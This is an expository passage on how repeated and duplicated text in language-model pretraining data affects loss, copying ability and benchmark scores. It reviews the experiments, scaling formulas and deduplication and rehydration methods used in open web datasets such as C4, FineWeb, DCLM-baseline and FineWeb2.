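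The damage can also appear and then fade within one training run. When repeats made up 90% of the tokens, the held-out loss of some models fell, rose in the middle of training, and then fell again, a pattern researchers call double descent. With 50% repeats, the loss reached a long plateau instead of rising. Further training helps a model whose loss is in such a rise or plateau.

### Damage to copying

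Average loss hides an effect on one particular skill, which is continuing a pattern from earlier in the same text. Language models do this partly with induction heads. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier positions in a text to the current one, and an induction head works in a circuit of two. Suppose a story has mentioned "Dursley", which the model splits into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has now reached "D", "urs" again. The circuit works as follows:

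- The first head attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so the earlier "ley" carries the record "came after urs".
- The second head, at the current "urs", finds the earlier token with that record. This step is called prefix matching.
- The second head then raises the probability of the token it found, "ley".

The same circuit works on a name, a line of code or a string of random tokens because it depends only on the earlier text. This makes it a clear example of a general skill rather than a stored passage.

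Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by measuring models' loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times in a row. When repeated data made up 3% of the training tokens, at the worst repeat count, general held-out loss matched that of a model at most 1.15 times smaller trained without repeats. On the copying test, several models performed like models three times smaller trained without repeats. A 300-million-parameter model would predict ordinary text like a model of about 260 million parameters but copy like one of 100 million. When two-layer models were trained on 50% repeated data at the worst repeat count, their loss did not improve from one copy of the paragraph to the next.

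The same damage appears in predictions of individual words. In a one-layer model trained only on unique text, the probability of "ters" after "Pot" was above 97% for each of the last three mentions of the Potters. In the model trained with repeats, it was below 4%. Two-layer models, the smallest kind with true induction heads, were tested on predicting "ley" in the invented word "unDursleyish". The probability was 68% in the model trained only on unique text and 0.4% in the one trained with repeats.

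The link to induction heads themselves is weaker. At 3% repeated data, prefix matching fell on average to the level of a model 1.47 times smaller, though the paper elsewhere gives a factor of two. Either figure is larger than the damage to general loss, but prefix matching was hurt more than general loss only when repeats were a small share of the data. The team also tried to measure each head's contribution to a prediction, but could not tell whether the induction head had weakened or other heads were interfering with it.

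Some of the harm persists after the memorised text is lost. The team took models pre-trained on 90% repeated text, at the most harmful repeat count, and fine-tuned them on unique Python code. The models soon lost most of what they had memorised, but they still performed worse than models trained on Python from scratch, by the equivalent of a 1.6-fold reduction in model size.

### Budgets that grow with the model

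Hernandez and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which is 125 tokens per parameter for the 800-million-parameter model and 10,000 for one with 10 million. The Chinchilla study, published the same year by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, led many developers to treat about 20 tokens per parameter as the best use of a given amount of computation. Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated the experiment with token budgets based on this rule. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on educational web text that its makers had already deduplicated. Repeats again made up 10% of the training tokens, and the repeat count ranged from 1 to as many as 20,000.

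Held-out loss again peaked at an intermediate repeat count. Across 25 combinations of model size and training length, the peak was 1.0 to 4.2% above the clean baseline, with a median of 3.1%. Training for a quarter of the standard length, or for four times as long, hardly moved the repeat count at which the peak occurred. Model size did move it:

| | 34M parameters | 344M parameters |
|---|---|---|
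| Training tokens | 0.68 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Most harmful repeat count | about 1,400 | about 155 |
| Distinct tokens in the repeated set | about 50,000 | about 4.5 million |
| Repeated set as a share of training tokens | 0.007% | 0.065% |
| Clean run with the same loss | 81% of the compute | 67% of the compute |

The fitted trend predicts that the worst repeat count for an 800-million-parameter model is about 66. This agrees fairly well with the count of about 100 that Hernandez and colleagues found, given that they used a different dataset and six times as many training tokens.

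The last row of the table needs more explanation, because it turns a loss increase of a few percent into a waste of up to a third of the compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of their six clean runs at 20 tokens per parameter:

L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^(−0.317)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, estimated as six per parameter per token. The constant 2.365 is the loss that training would approach with unlimited compute. For the 344-million-parameter model, C is about 1.42 × 10¹⁹, and the curve gives a loss of 2.93 for a run without repeats. With 67% of that compute, the loss is 3.01, only 2.6% higher, because the curve is nearly flat by this point. Repeats that raise the loss by 2.6% have therefore wasted a third of the compute.

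On the same curve, a loss increase of about 3.5% for the smallest model corresponds to only 19% of the compute. The compute figures rise with model size because the curve flattens, even though the percentage increase in loss does not rise. In this comparison, the flattening accounts for the growth in damage that Chudnovsky and colleagues describe.

The conversion is also sensitive to small errors. The curve has three adjustable constants and is fitted to six points, which it misses by up to about 0.015. An error of that size in the loss of the 344-million-parameter run would move the 67% figure to anywhere between 62% and 72%. The calculation uses the distance between the loss and the floor, so errors in the floor matter too. Chudnovsky and colleagues write that the smaller models lie closer to the floor and so have less certain figures, but their formula puts the smallest model's loss about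 2.4 above the floor and the largest model's less than 0.6 above it. The most quoted figure is therefore the most sensitive to an error in the floor. The team reports that this figure held up when they left out each of the six points in turn, but they trained only one model per setting, so the random variation between runs is unknown.

Another claim in the paper conflicts with the paper's own numbers. According to the abstract, the most damaging amount of repeated data "grows more quickly than compute", but the fitted size of the worst repeated set is proportional to C^0.93, where C is compute. Because the exponent is below 1, the set grows more slowly than compute: ten times the compute makes it about 8.5 times larger. It does grow faster than the training data, since ten times the compute allows for a model about 3.2 times larger and 3.2 times as many tokens. In the table, the worst set's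 share of the training tokens rises ninefold.

The exponents also depend on what counts as a parameter. In the smallest model, 29 million of the 34 million parameters belong to the tables that convert tokens to and from lists of numbers. Without these tables, the largest model is 34 times the size of the smallest instead of ten times. Judging by the smallest and largest models, the worst repeat count would then fall roughly as the 0.6th power of model size, compared with the 0.96th power in the published fit.

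### Copies that only a stronger model treats as copies

Both experiments used exact copies, but Kazdan and colleagues studied copies that differed in wording. Besides the translations described earlier, they compared gradients for texts in which they had replaced 5% of the characters, dropped 5% of the words, or capitalised every other letter. In weak models, gradients depended mostly on surface features such as language and capitalisation. Early in training, comparing gradients could barely separate altered copies from unrelated texts. The method became more accurate as training went on, and larger models reached any given accuracy in fewer steps.

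A dataset may thus contain more effective copies for a strong model than for a weak one. Kazdan and colleagues put this into a formula. Suppose a model trains on n documents, each expressing one of K equally common meanings in its own words. Let σ² be the variance of a single document's gradient, and let ρ be the share of that variance due to meaning, with the rest due to wording. Gradients of documents with different meanings are unrelated, while those with the same meaning have a correlation of ρ. Each document has on average (n − 1)/K others with the same meaning, so the variance of the average gradient is

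(σ²/n) × [1 + ρ(n − 1)/K]

For n fully independent documents it would be σ²/n. The effective number of documents is therefore

n_eff = n / [1 + ρ(n − 1)/K]

If a million documents express 100,000 meanings, each meaning occurs about ten times. At ρ = 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so the documents count as about 167,000. They count as 500,000 for a weaker model with ρ = 0.1, and as about 91,000 for exact copies, where ρ is 1. Adding more documents with the same 100,000 meanings can never raise the effective number at ρ = 0.5 above K/ρ, or 200,000.

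When some meanings are more common than others, K becomes 1/Σw², where w is each meaning's share of the data. This formula makes concentrated repetition look very damaging. In the earlier example of 100 distinct documents, 99 occur once and one occurs 101 times. The sum of the squared shares is about 0.26, so the 100 documents count as about four. But K is based on how often two random draws from the data coincide, and a model could still learn something from each of the other 99 documents.

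More generally, the effective number always rises with n, however slowly, so the formula can describe wasted documents but not repeats that make a model worse than it would have been without them.

Kazdan and colleagues also looked for near-copies in a real collection. They computed embeddings for about 190 million documents of deduplicated educational web text, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. Neighbours get closer as a sample grows. If embeddings were spread evenly over d dimensions, the average gap between nearest neighbours in a sample of N documents would shrink in proportion to N^(−2/d). For d = 128, making the sample ten times larger would reduce the gap by only about 3.5%.

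The team fitted a power law to the smaller samples. The gap followed it up to about a million documents but shrank much faster beyond about ten million, probably because a small sample rarely contains both members of a similar pair. If a document has one close match among the 190 million, a random sample of a million includes that match about one time in 190, while a sample of 100 million includes it more than half the time. A developer who checks a small sample for redundancy will therefore underestimate the redundancy of the whole set. In a set of 44 million documents written by language models, the gap began to depart from the power law at about a tenth of the size.

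Texts can be close in embedding space without being copies, as the false positives that Li and colleagues found in *CuraWeb* show. Kazdan and colleagues also note that their embedding model does not use its dimensions evenly. The finding is therefore more reliable as a warning about small samples than as a count of semantic duplicates.

The team drew documents at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters at the Chinchilla ratio and compared each with a model trained on almost entirely unique text. With a small pool, the smallest models performed nearly as well as expected, but the shortfall grew quickly with model size. A developer who extrapolated from small models trained on such a pool would underestimate a large model's loss.

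In this experiment, a model with ten times the parameters also trained on ten times the tokens, so it repeated each document in the pool ten times as often. The larger penalty therefore does not show that the same number of repeats harms a larger model more. The team's correction formula, which covers both changes, makes the percentage increase in loss proportional to a power of compute divided by a power of the pool size. It reproduced the measured losses with an average error of 0.77%. The formula requires the loss of an equally large run on unique text, which a developer short of data cannot measure and has to estimate.

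### Repeating the whole corpus

Drawing from a finite pool repeats every document about equally often, much as training for several epochs does. Developers had reason to think this fairly safe, because Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training for up to about four epochs is nearly as useful as training on the same amount of fresh data. But the total amount of repetition is a poor guide to the harm. After four epochs, three quarters of the training tokens are repeats, while in the experiment by Hernandez and colleagues, repeats of a small set filled only 10% of the tokens and yet cut a model's effective size by more than half.

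The loss formula from the previous section explains part of the contrast. If every document occurs four times, each has the same share of the average loss as it would with one copy, so no document gains weight at the expense of the others. The model does take more training steps on the same material, and each extra pass gives it another chance to memorise, but four passes are far fewer than the hundred or more that did the most damage in the uneven experiments.

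The safe number of epochs also depends on the training settings. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models of 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens, using either one pass over a large amount of text or several passes over less. With their usual weight decay, a setting that keeps shrinking the parameters during training, the normalised average score on 22 benchmark tasks was 0.550 with one epoch and 0.489 with ten. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-epoch score to 0.523, recovering more than half of the difference. With weight decay adjusted this way, ten epochs on a strictly filtered web dataset beat one epoch on the original dataset, which was ten times larger. Because the filtered text was better to begin with, the result shows that quality can outweigh repetition, but not whether ten epochs would be harmless on ordinary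 text.

More recent studies try to predict how much repetition harms a model. Muennighoff and colleagues had counted a repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one, so in their formula extra epochs can stop helping but can never make a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a separate penalty for overfitting, which increases with more repeats, larger models and smaller datasets. They report that strong weight decay reduces this overfitting by about 70%. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, propose a formula in which model size and data size interact. They estimate that hiding random parts of the input during training helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data. The benefit of repetition also depends on the training objective. *Data Repetition Beats Data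 Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work in which diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked text, gain much more from repeated data than models that predict the next token.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured most directly how much less a model gains from repeated text than from fresh text. For each repeated run, they found how much fresh text would have given the same loss in a single epoch. Four epochs over a billion tokens were equivalent to about 3.4 billion fresh tokens for a model with 59 million parameters, and about 2.8 billion for one with a billion parameters. A second epoch was nearly as useful as fresh data in every setting they tried. However, in about a quarter of the repeated runs that had a comparison, the model ended up worse than after one epoch on the same text, which can't be explained by counting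 each repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one.

They found that one quantity predicts most of the cost:

z = (R − 1) × N/U

Here R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. The extra loss, compared with training on fresh text for equally long, is about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error that does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. For a model with 300 million parameters trained on 1.5 billion unique tokens, z is 0.6 after four epochs and the extra loss is 0.012. After sixteen epochs, z is 3 and the extra loss is 0.066.

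The formula reconciles reports that seemed to conflict about model size. If the corpus stays fixed while the model grows, N/U rises and the best number of epochs falls. In Chai and Xiong's runs on a billion unique tokens, it fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, N/U stays constant and the best number hardly changes. The finite pools of Kazdan and colleagues are a more extreme case. With the pool fixed, a model ten times larger has ten times the N/U and also makes ten times as many passes, so z rises at least a hundredfold, which is enough to explain most of the extra damage to their larger models.

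The harm from repetition depends on more than its amount. Chai and Xiong compared runs with equal numbers of parameters, unique tokens and training tokens, and found a higher loss when the repeats were concentrated on fewer documents than when they were spread evenly. Repeating one portion of the data several times before moving on to the next also raised the loss, by up to 0.46 bits per byte, which is several times the increase from sixteen evenly spread epochs in the example above. Text that is easier to predict lost its value faster with repetition.

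### From small runs to frontier models

All of these models are small. The largest run by Chudnovsky and colleagues used 6.9 billion tokens, while Kazdan and colleagues put the training data of Meta's Llama 4 models at up to 40 trillion, nearly 6,000 times as much. When extended to larger models, the formula for the most harmful number of repeats reaches 1 at about 62 billion parameters, which would implausibly make a single copy the worst case. Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the formula must fail for very large models. Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated their own trend to predict substantial damage from as few as two repeats in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They noted that this assumes only 100 billion training tokens and that longer training would probably reduce the damage.

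Larger experiments give some reason to doubt that prediction, though they do not test it directly. In the runs by Fang and colleagues at 12.6 billion parameters, two epochs lowered the best benchmark score only from 0.550 to 0.546. But those runs repeated the whole dataset, and the prediction is about repeating a small part of it. None of these teams planted a small repeated set in the training data of a model that large.

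Stronger regularisation might lower the peak or move it to another repeat count. Hernandez and colleagues did not vary weight decay or other regularisation, and Chudnovsky and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01. Lovelace and colleagues cut overfitting by 70% with a weight decay 100 times as large. Both teams that planted a small repeated set measured only prediction error, so it is uncertain how much of the damage would appear in a chatbot's answers, especially after the further training developers do before release.

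The experiment is even further from practice for semantic duplicates, because the training runs used exact repeats in their place. Kazdan and colleagues describe this substitute as a worst case. Unlike an exact copy, a translation also gives a model practice in a second language, a benefit their experiment cannot measure.

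## Does removing duplicates make models better?

The repeats in those experiments were chosen at random, but copied text on the web is concentrated in certain kinds of page, so removing it changes the mix of text as well as the amount of repetition. The first large comparison of raw and deduplicated text found only benefits, but later work on much bigger collections found that thorough deduplication can make a dataset worse.

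### The case for deduplication

The standard view goes back to Lee and colleagues, who ran their MinHash and suffix-array tools on four English collections:

| Collection | Content | Near-duplicate examples | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | news articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | single news sentences | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B | English Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

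Most groups of near-duplicates in C4, about 1.8 million, were pairs. But 280 groups had more than 5,000 members, and the largest had about 251,000. Wikipedia's few near-duplicates were mostly software-generated pages, such as the results of sports events.

The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three versions of C4: the original, one without near-duplicates and one without repeated passages. Each model generated 100,000 texts with no prompt. A token counted as copied if it was part of a 50-token run that appears verbatim in the training data. After one epoch of training, 1.93% of the tokens from the model trained on the original data were copied, compared with 0.19% for the model trained without near-duplicates and 0.14% for the one trained without repeated passages.

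Models copied more when they were given prompts. When the prompt was the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training example, the model trained on the original data closely reproduced the real continuation more than 40% of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data also copied more often from duplicated examples than from unique ones, so Lee and colleagues suggest that stricter deduplication may be needed to end memorisation.

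The team found no drop in performance to offset this gain. They measured performance by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. On held-out C4 pages with no copies elsewhere, the three models did about equally well. On Wikipedia text, removing repeated passages from C4 lowered perplexity by almost 3 points, while runs of a smaller model with different random starting points varied by about 1 point. The deduplicated datasets were also up to 19% smaller, so the same number of epochs took fewer training steps.

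Copies shared between the training and held-out data had also distorted published scores. Transformer-XL, an earlier language model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 21.77 on the official held-out text. Its perplexity was 10.11 on held-out sentences with a near-copy in the training data and 23.58 on unique sentences. Developers who choose between models using the official score will tend to favour those that memorise more.

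Lee and colleagues concluded that thorough deduplication matters more than the choice of technique. Their evidence was limited to perplexity and copied output. They did not test the models on benchmark tasks, such as answering exam questions, or look for harm from deduplication, though they named two possible harms. Deduplication could hurt performance on tasks that depend on memorisation, such as answering factual questions without looking anything up. Credit lines often recur across documents, so deduplication could also delete them and leave the text they belong to.

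### When thorough deduplication leaves worse data

Penedo and colleagues tested the idea on a far larger collection while building FineWeb. They started from 96 Common Crawl snapshots, about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. To compare versions of the data, they trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on each version, using a different random sample of 350 billion tokens for each model to reduce the effect of chance. They then averaged the models' scores on a set of benchmark tasks.

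The team first tried global deduplication, which looks for copies across all the snapshots. They began with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, dropping any document that matched one they had already kept. This reduced the collection to 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on it scored little better than models trained without deduplication. They also scored far below models trained on RefinedWeb, a strong rival dataset of filtered and deduplicated web pages. The team then deduplicated each snapshot separately and left copies in different snapshots alone. This kept 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on them matched the performance of those trained on RefinedWeb.

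To find out why, the team examined a snapshot from late 2013. Global deduplication had removed about 460 billion of its tokens and kept about 31 billion. That is a tenth of the data according to the paper, though these token counts give about 6%. The team deduplicated the removed part on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on each part. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more adverts, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

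The order of the work explains much of this result. A good page that stayed online for years appears in many snapshots, so the procedure kept its newest version and deleted the one from 2013. A junk page that vanished soon after 2013 had no later copy and stayed in. The same process changes the balance of the whole dataset. Suppose each of 50 snapshots contains the same 100 good pages and 100 junk pages that disappear before the next crawl:

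| | Good pages | Junk pages | Share of good pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each snapshot deduplicated separately | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Global deduplication | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |

Global deduplication loses none of the good pages in this example, but if a model trains on a random sample of what remains, almost all of its training data will be junk.

Many of the copies are the same page, collected again when the crawler revisited it. Penedo and colleagues removed 71.5% of the tokens when they kept only one document per web address across the separately deduplicated snapshots. A page can therefore have a high copy count because it stayed online and the crawler kept returning to it, even if nobody republished it.

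These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. C4 comes from a single snapshot, taken in 2019, so when Lee and colleagues deduplicated it, they were removing copies within one snapshot. Penedo and colleagues also found deduplication within a snapshot useful. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from removing copies from groups of hundreds of thousands, and that doing the same to groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm.

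The team also tried four lighter forms of global deduplication on top of the separate deduplication. One kept a single page per address, and the others removed repeated lines, repeated lines of at least ten words, or repeated blocks of three lines. Each removed between 71.5% and 85% of the tokens, and all of them lowered scores.

The team also used the 2013 snapshot to find new filters. They treated the part that the earlier deduplication had kept as a sample of bad text, and a separately deduplicated version of the whole snapshot as a sample of good text. They then looked for simple statistics that differed between the two. For example, pages in which few lines end with punctuation were much more common in the bad sample. Three filters based on these statistics removed about 22% of the tokens in a test snapshot and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%.

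### Copies do harm, but copied documents are better

Deduplication reduces harmful repetition, but if good pages attract more copies, it also takes weight away from good documents. Fang and colleagues separated these two effects using DCLM-baseline, an open dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens. Its makers deduplicated a large set of web pages in separate portions, called shards, so many copies in different shards remained. They then used a quality classifier to select the top 10% of the pages.

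The share of near-duplicates in a dataset rises as a developer collects more of the web. When Fang and colleagues built the dataset from a moderate number of archive files, 33% of it consisted of near-duplicates. With 20 times as many files, the share was 83%.

The team selected 138 billion tokens from DCLM-baseline in four ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each selection. The main score is an average over 22 tasks, adjusted so that guessing scores zero. MMLU is a large set of four-option exam questions, on which guessing scores about 25%.

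| How the team chose the documents | Repeats in the selection | Average on 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of copies as a whole | many | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Deduplicate globally, then draw at random | almost none | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Draw at random from the dataset as it is | few | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Take one copy of each document that had at least seven | none or few | 45.8 | 40.0 |

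The selection that kept whole groups had the same duplication as the full dataset, on a smaller scale. The model trained on it scored more than ten points lower than the one trained on the random draw from the same data, and did no better than guessing on MMLU. The repeats are the most likely cause, because both selections came from the same mixture of good and bad pages.

The random draw and the globally deduplicated selection both contain few repeats. They differ in which documents they favour. The 138 billion tokens are about 3.6% of the dataset, so a document that occurs once has roughly a 3.6% chance of selection. For a document with ten copies, the chance that at least one gets in is

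1 − (1 − 0.036)¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

In the random draw, a much-copied document has only about a 5% chance of appearing twice or more, so the draw favours such documents without repeating many of them. Global deduplication gives every document the same chance, and it scored 2.7 points lower. Keeping only documents with at least seven copies is a more direct test of the same idea. This selection discarded over 96% of the documents and still had the highest average, although the random draw did better on MMLU.

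The evidence that repeats do harm looks stronger than the evidence for exactly how well copying indicates quality. Fang and colleagues also tested a version of the dataset that another team had deduplicated with its own tool. The average score rose from 41.7 to 43.6, only 0.8 points below the random draw, so much of the 2.7-point gap depends on the choice of tool. The large gap on MMLU may also arise partly because models of this size have only just begun to do better than guessing, and a small difference in the data could decide whether a model does so. At 12 billion parameters, the model trained on the globally deduplicated data scored 56.8 on MMLU, and the one trained on the ordinary dataset scored 58.3.

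That larger comparison is also the best evidence that leftover copies can be harmless. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 55.0 on the 22 tasks when trained on a sample of DCLM-baseline with no further deduplication and 53.3 when trained on the deduplicated version. The advantage of the version without further deduplication shrank as the team used less text and repeated it more. At ten epochs, the deduplicated version scored higher on the 22 tasks (49.5 to 49.0) but still lower on MMLU (51.4 to 52.9). These differences are small, and there is no clear point in the results at which deduplication starts to help.

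A developer can use copy counts to help choose documents, and avoid the harm from repetition by including each chosen document only once. Fang and colleagues ranked every document by its quality-classifier score and by its copy count, then selected documents by the worse of their two ranks. Training on one copy of each top-ranked document gave scores of 46.1 on the 22 tasks and 46.0 on MMLU, the best results in the study. Training on four copies of a smaller number of top documents gave 44.6 and 38.5.

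The paper also reports scores of 41.7 and 28.5 for ranking by copy count alone. These are identical to the scores for global deduplication, and the first is well below the 45.8 for documents with at least seven copies. One of these entries may be an error, so the figures are weak evidence of how well copy counts work alone.

When good text is scarce, a training set can't include each document only once. The team simulated this by cutting the dataset to 280 billion tokens with its duplication intact, then choosing 138 billion of those tokens. Keeping the original duplication gave an average of 34.1 again. Spreading the repeats evenly, so that the model saw each document about three times, raised the average to 40.4. Giving the best documents up to five copies and weaker ones fewer raised it to 41.2, so most of the gain came from evening out the repeats.

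### Why small test runs hide the harm

In several of these comparisons, the data with no global deduplication did well partly because the model trained on a small sample of it, which kept the extra weight on good pages but few of the repeats. Penedo and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which 100 snapshots of 200 billion tokens are all identical. Every document then has 100 copies in a dataset of 20 trillion tokens. The average number of copies in a random sample is the sample's share of the data times 100:

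| Tokens in the training run | Average copies of each document |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.005 |
| 28 billion | 0.14 |
| 350 billion | 1.75 |
| 1 trillion | 5 |
| 20 trillion | 100 |

The comparison that favoured separate deduplication trained models on 350 billion tokens, so even in this worst case they would have seen each document about twice. Training on the whole dataset would repeat its most persistent pages far more often. The result therefore supports giving those pages more weight, but it does not show that a full-length run can safely use all of their copies.

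Selecting whole groups of copies avoids this problem, but it can mislead in the opposite direction if the model stays small. The harm from repetition can be roughly estimated with Chai and Xiong's measure, (R − 1) × N/U. If 83% of the 138 billion tokens are extra copies, the 7-billion-parameter model has about 23 billion unique tokens and sees each nearly six times, so the measure is about 1.5. On the full 3.8 trillion tokens, the same model would have about 650 billion unique tokens, and the measure would fall to about 0.05. It would return to about 1.5 for a model with 190 billion parameters, the size given by the Chinchilla ratio for that much text. The formula assumes evenly spread repeats, so the calculation only shows how the risk changes with model and dataset size.

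The length of training also limits what we can learn from a well-known comparison between two sets of released models. In 2023, the research group EleutherAI published its Pythia models in two versions, one trained on a collection called the Pile and the other on a deduplicated copy of it. The two versions did about equally well on benchmarks. Both trained on about 300 billion tokens, but the deduplicated collection contained only about 207 billion, so the models trained on it went through it about 1.45 times. Both versions therefore saw repeated text, in one case because the Pile contained uneven numbers of copies and in the other because training started a second pass. We can't tell from their similar scores what deduplication does when the amount of fresh text is the same.

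### Putting chosen copies back

*FineWeb2*, the multilingual dataset, combines global deduplication with deliberate repetition in a method called rehydration. Its makers first remove near-duplicates across all snapshots, separately for each language, and then restore copies of the documents that seem worth repeating:

- The program keeps one document from each group of near-duplicates and records how many the group contained.
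- It runs quality filters over the surviving documents. These remove, for example, pages with too much internal repetition or too few common words of the language.
- For each group size, it calculates the share of documents that the filters removed. A low share suggests that groups of this size contain good text.
- It gives a weight of 10 to the group size with the lowest removal rate and a weight of 1 to every size above the average rate. Sizes in between get intermediate weights.
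- It includes each document that passed the filters as many times as its weight.

If g is the removal rate for the whole language and r_min is the lowest rate for any group size, linear interpolation gives a group size with rate r the weight

w = 1 + 9 × (g − r)/(g − r_min)

Suppose the filters remove 50% of all documents, including 30% of those from groups of 20, 40% of those from groups of five, and 60% of those without copies. Documents from groups of 20 then get a weight of 10, those from groups of five get 5.5, and those without copies get 1.

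In French, the filters removed an above-average share of both the documents with no copies and those from the largest duplicate groups, so estimated quality was highest for groups of intermediate size. Most of the other languages the team checked had the same pattern, though the best group size varied with the amount of text available.

The low quality of uncopied pages fits the 2013 snapshot, but the largest groups are low quality for a different reason. Legal notices, adverts and templates can spread to thousands of sites without anyone choosing them for their content. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same division among repeated passages. The most frequent were mainly page templates, menus, copyright notices and adverts, while those with few copies included ordinary paragraphs,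 quotations and reposted text.

An earlier open dataset, TxT360 (2024), had also removed copies globally and then restored some, but with fixed, hand-chosen weights. *FineWeb2* reports that documents with two to five copies occur three times in TxT360, those with up to 100 five times, those with up to 1,000 eight times, and those with more ten times. A template with 5,000 copies would get the highest weight in TxT360, while the removal rates in FineWeb2 would probably give it the lowest. Fixed cut-offs also suit only one size of dataset, because the same kinds of page form smaller groups in a smaller collection.

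The filters only approximate quality, and a filter that removes a harmless style of page would lower the weight of every group size where that style is common. The team checked the filters by training models on documents from different ranges of group size, and the results agreed closely with the removal rates. In further training runs of 350 billion tokens in nine languages, deduplication alone helped some languages much more than others. Rehydration usually improved results further, even in languages where deduplication had helped little.

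For languages with a lot of text, such a run may again use only part of the collection, so a weight of 10 raises a document's chance of being selected more than the number of times it repeats. But in a run of four epochs over the whole collection, a document with that weight would appear 40 times.

### Repeated passages inside different documents

Documents that remain after near-duplicates are removed can still share menus, notices and quotations. Wang and colleagues at Tencent measured how much of this repeated text remained in FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. Removing near-duplicates across the whole collection with MinHash reduced their version from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. They then split the remaining documents into lines and counted how often each line occurred. Lines that occurred only once made up 54.2% of the text by length, those that occurred two to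 four times made up 21.8%, and those that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1%.

Wang and colleagues remove some of these copies with a rule that depends on how common and how long a passage is. Their program divides documents into passages of at least 32 characters where possible, replaces the numbers in ordinary text with a placeholder, and counts identical passages across the collection. Replacing the numbers lets it match templates that differ only in a date or price. For a passage with C copies and a length of L characters, the number to keep is

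T = 1 + (g(C) − 1) × α(L), rounded up

g(C) = C × 0.97^(C − 1)

α(L) = 1 − L/512, or zero for passages longer than 512 characters

If g(C) is below 1, the program keeps one copy.

The function g comes from a side effect of working in shards. Suppose a program scatters the C copies of a passage at random over N shards, then removes the passage from any shard that contains it more than once. A copy survives only if the other C − 1 copies all land in other shards, which has probability (1 − 1/N)^(C − 1), so the expected number of survivors is C(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1). Wang and colleagues keep this formula but choose N to suit the data. Their final value of N is 100/3, which makes 1 − 1/N equal to 0.97.

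| Copies in the collection | Copies kept at 128 characters | Copies kept at 512 characters or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 33 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 |

The rule keeps most copies of a short phrase that occurs ten times, because the phrase may belong in each document. A long passage that occurs as often probably comes from a template or wholesale copying. To avoid cutting small holes in the text, the program removes a surplus copy only if it is part of a continuous stretch of at least 100 removable characters.

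To test the rule, the team trained models with 30 billion parameters on 295 billion tokens from each version of FineWeb-Edu and averaged their scores on eight benchmarks:

| Deduplication | Average score |
|---|---|
| None beyond that in FineWeb-Edu itself | 51.89 |
| Whole documents only | 51.51 |
| Whole documents, then one copy of each passage | 52.14 |
| Whole documents, then suffix arrays within shards | 52.79 |
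| Whole documents, then the new rule | 52.90 |
| The new rule only | 52.92 |

Removing near-duplicate documents again lowered the score slightly. The training run used less than 5% of the 6.28 trillion tokens, so, as in the earlier comparisons, the original version had the advantage of favouring much-copied documents while repeating few of them. All four methods of removing repeated passages helped, but the strictest, which kept a single copy of every passage, helped least.

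The new rule's lead over suffix arrays is only about 0.1 points. Scores on individual benchmarks varied much more, from 24.3 to 28.7 on one set of factual questions. The paper lists one result per method, so chance could account for the order of the top three. The evidence for removing passages at all is somewhat stronger, because models trained without them were ahead for much of the later part of training.

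A second test, on 562 billion tokens of web pages containing computer code, gave a larger gain. The rule removed about 11% of the text and raised the average over five benchmarks from 37.98 to 41.40, with improvements on all five. The model trained on more than half of this smaller collection, so it would have seen many more repeats without deduplication. The gain supports deduplicating such pages, but not this rule in particular, because the original version had received no extra document-level deduplication either and the team did not compare the rule with a simpler method on this data.

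### What open developers do now

Most open developers still begin by removing copies. They differ in how widely they search for them and in what they do with the copy counts afterwards:

| Dataset | Search for copies | Treatment of repeats |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | repeated blocks of three lines within one snapshot | none added |
| RefinedWeb | near-duplicate documents and exact passages | none added |
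| FineWeb | near-duplicates within each snapshot | copies in different snapshots remain |
| DCLM-baseline | within shards | copies in different shards remain |
| TxT360 | global | up to ten copies, based on group size |
| FineWeb2 | global within each language | up to ten copies, based on estimated quality for each group size |
| Olmo 3 web data | global, starting with exact copies | extra copies of highly rated documents |

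The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which developed Olmo 3, treats deduplication and repetition as separate decisions. In Olmo 3, the number of extra copies of a document depends on the document's rating, while in FineWeb2 it depends on how many copies were in the original data.

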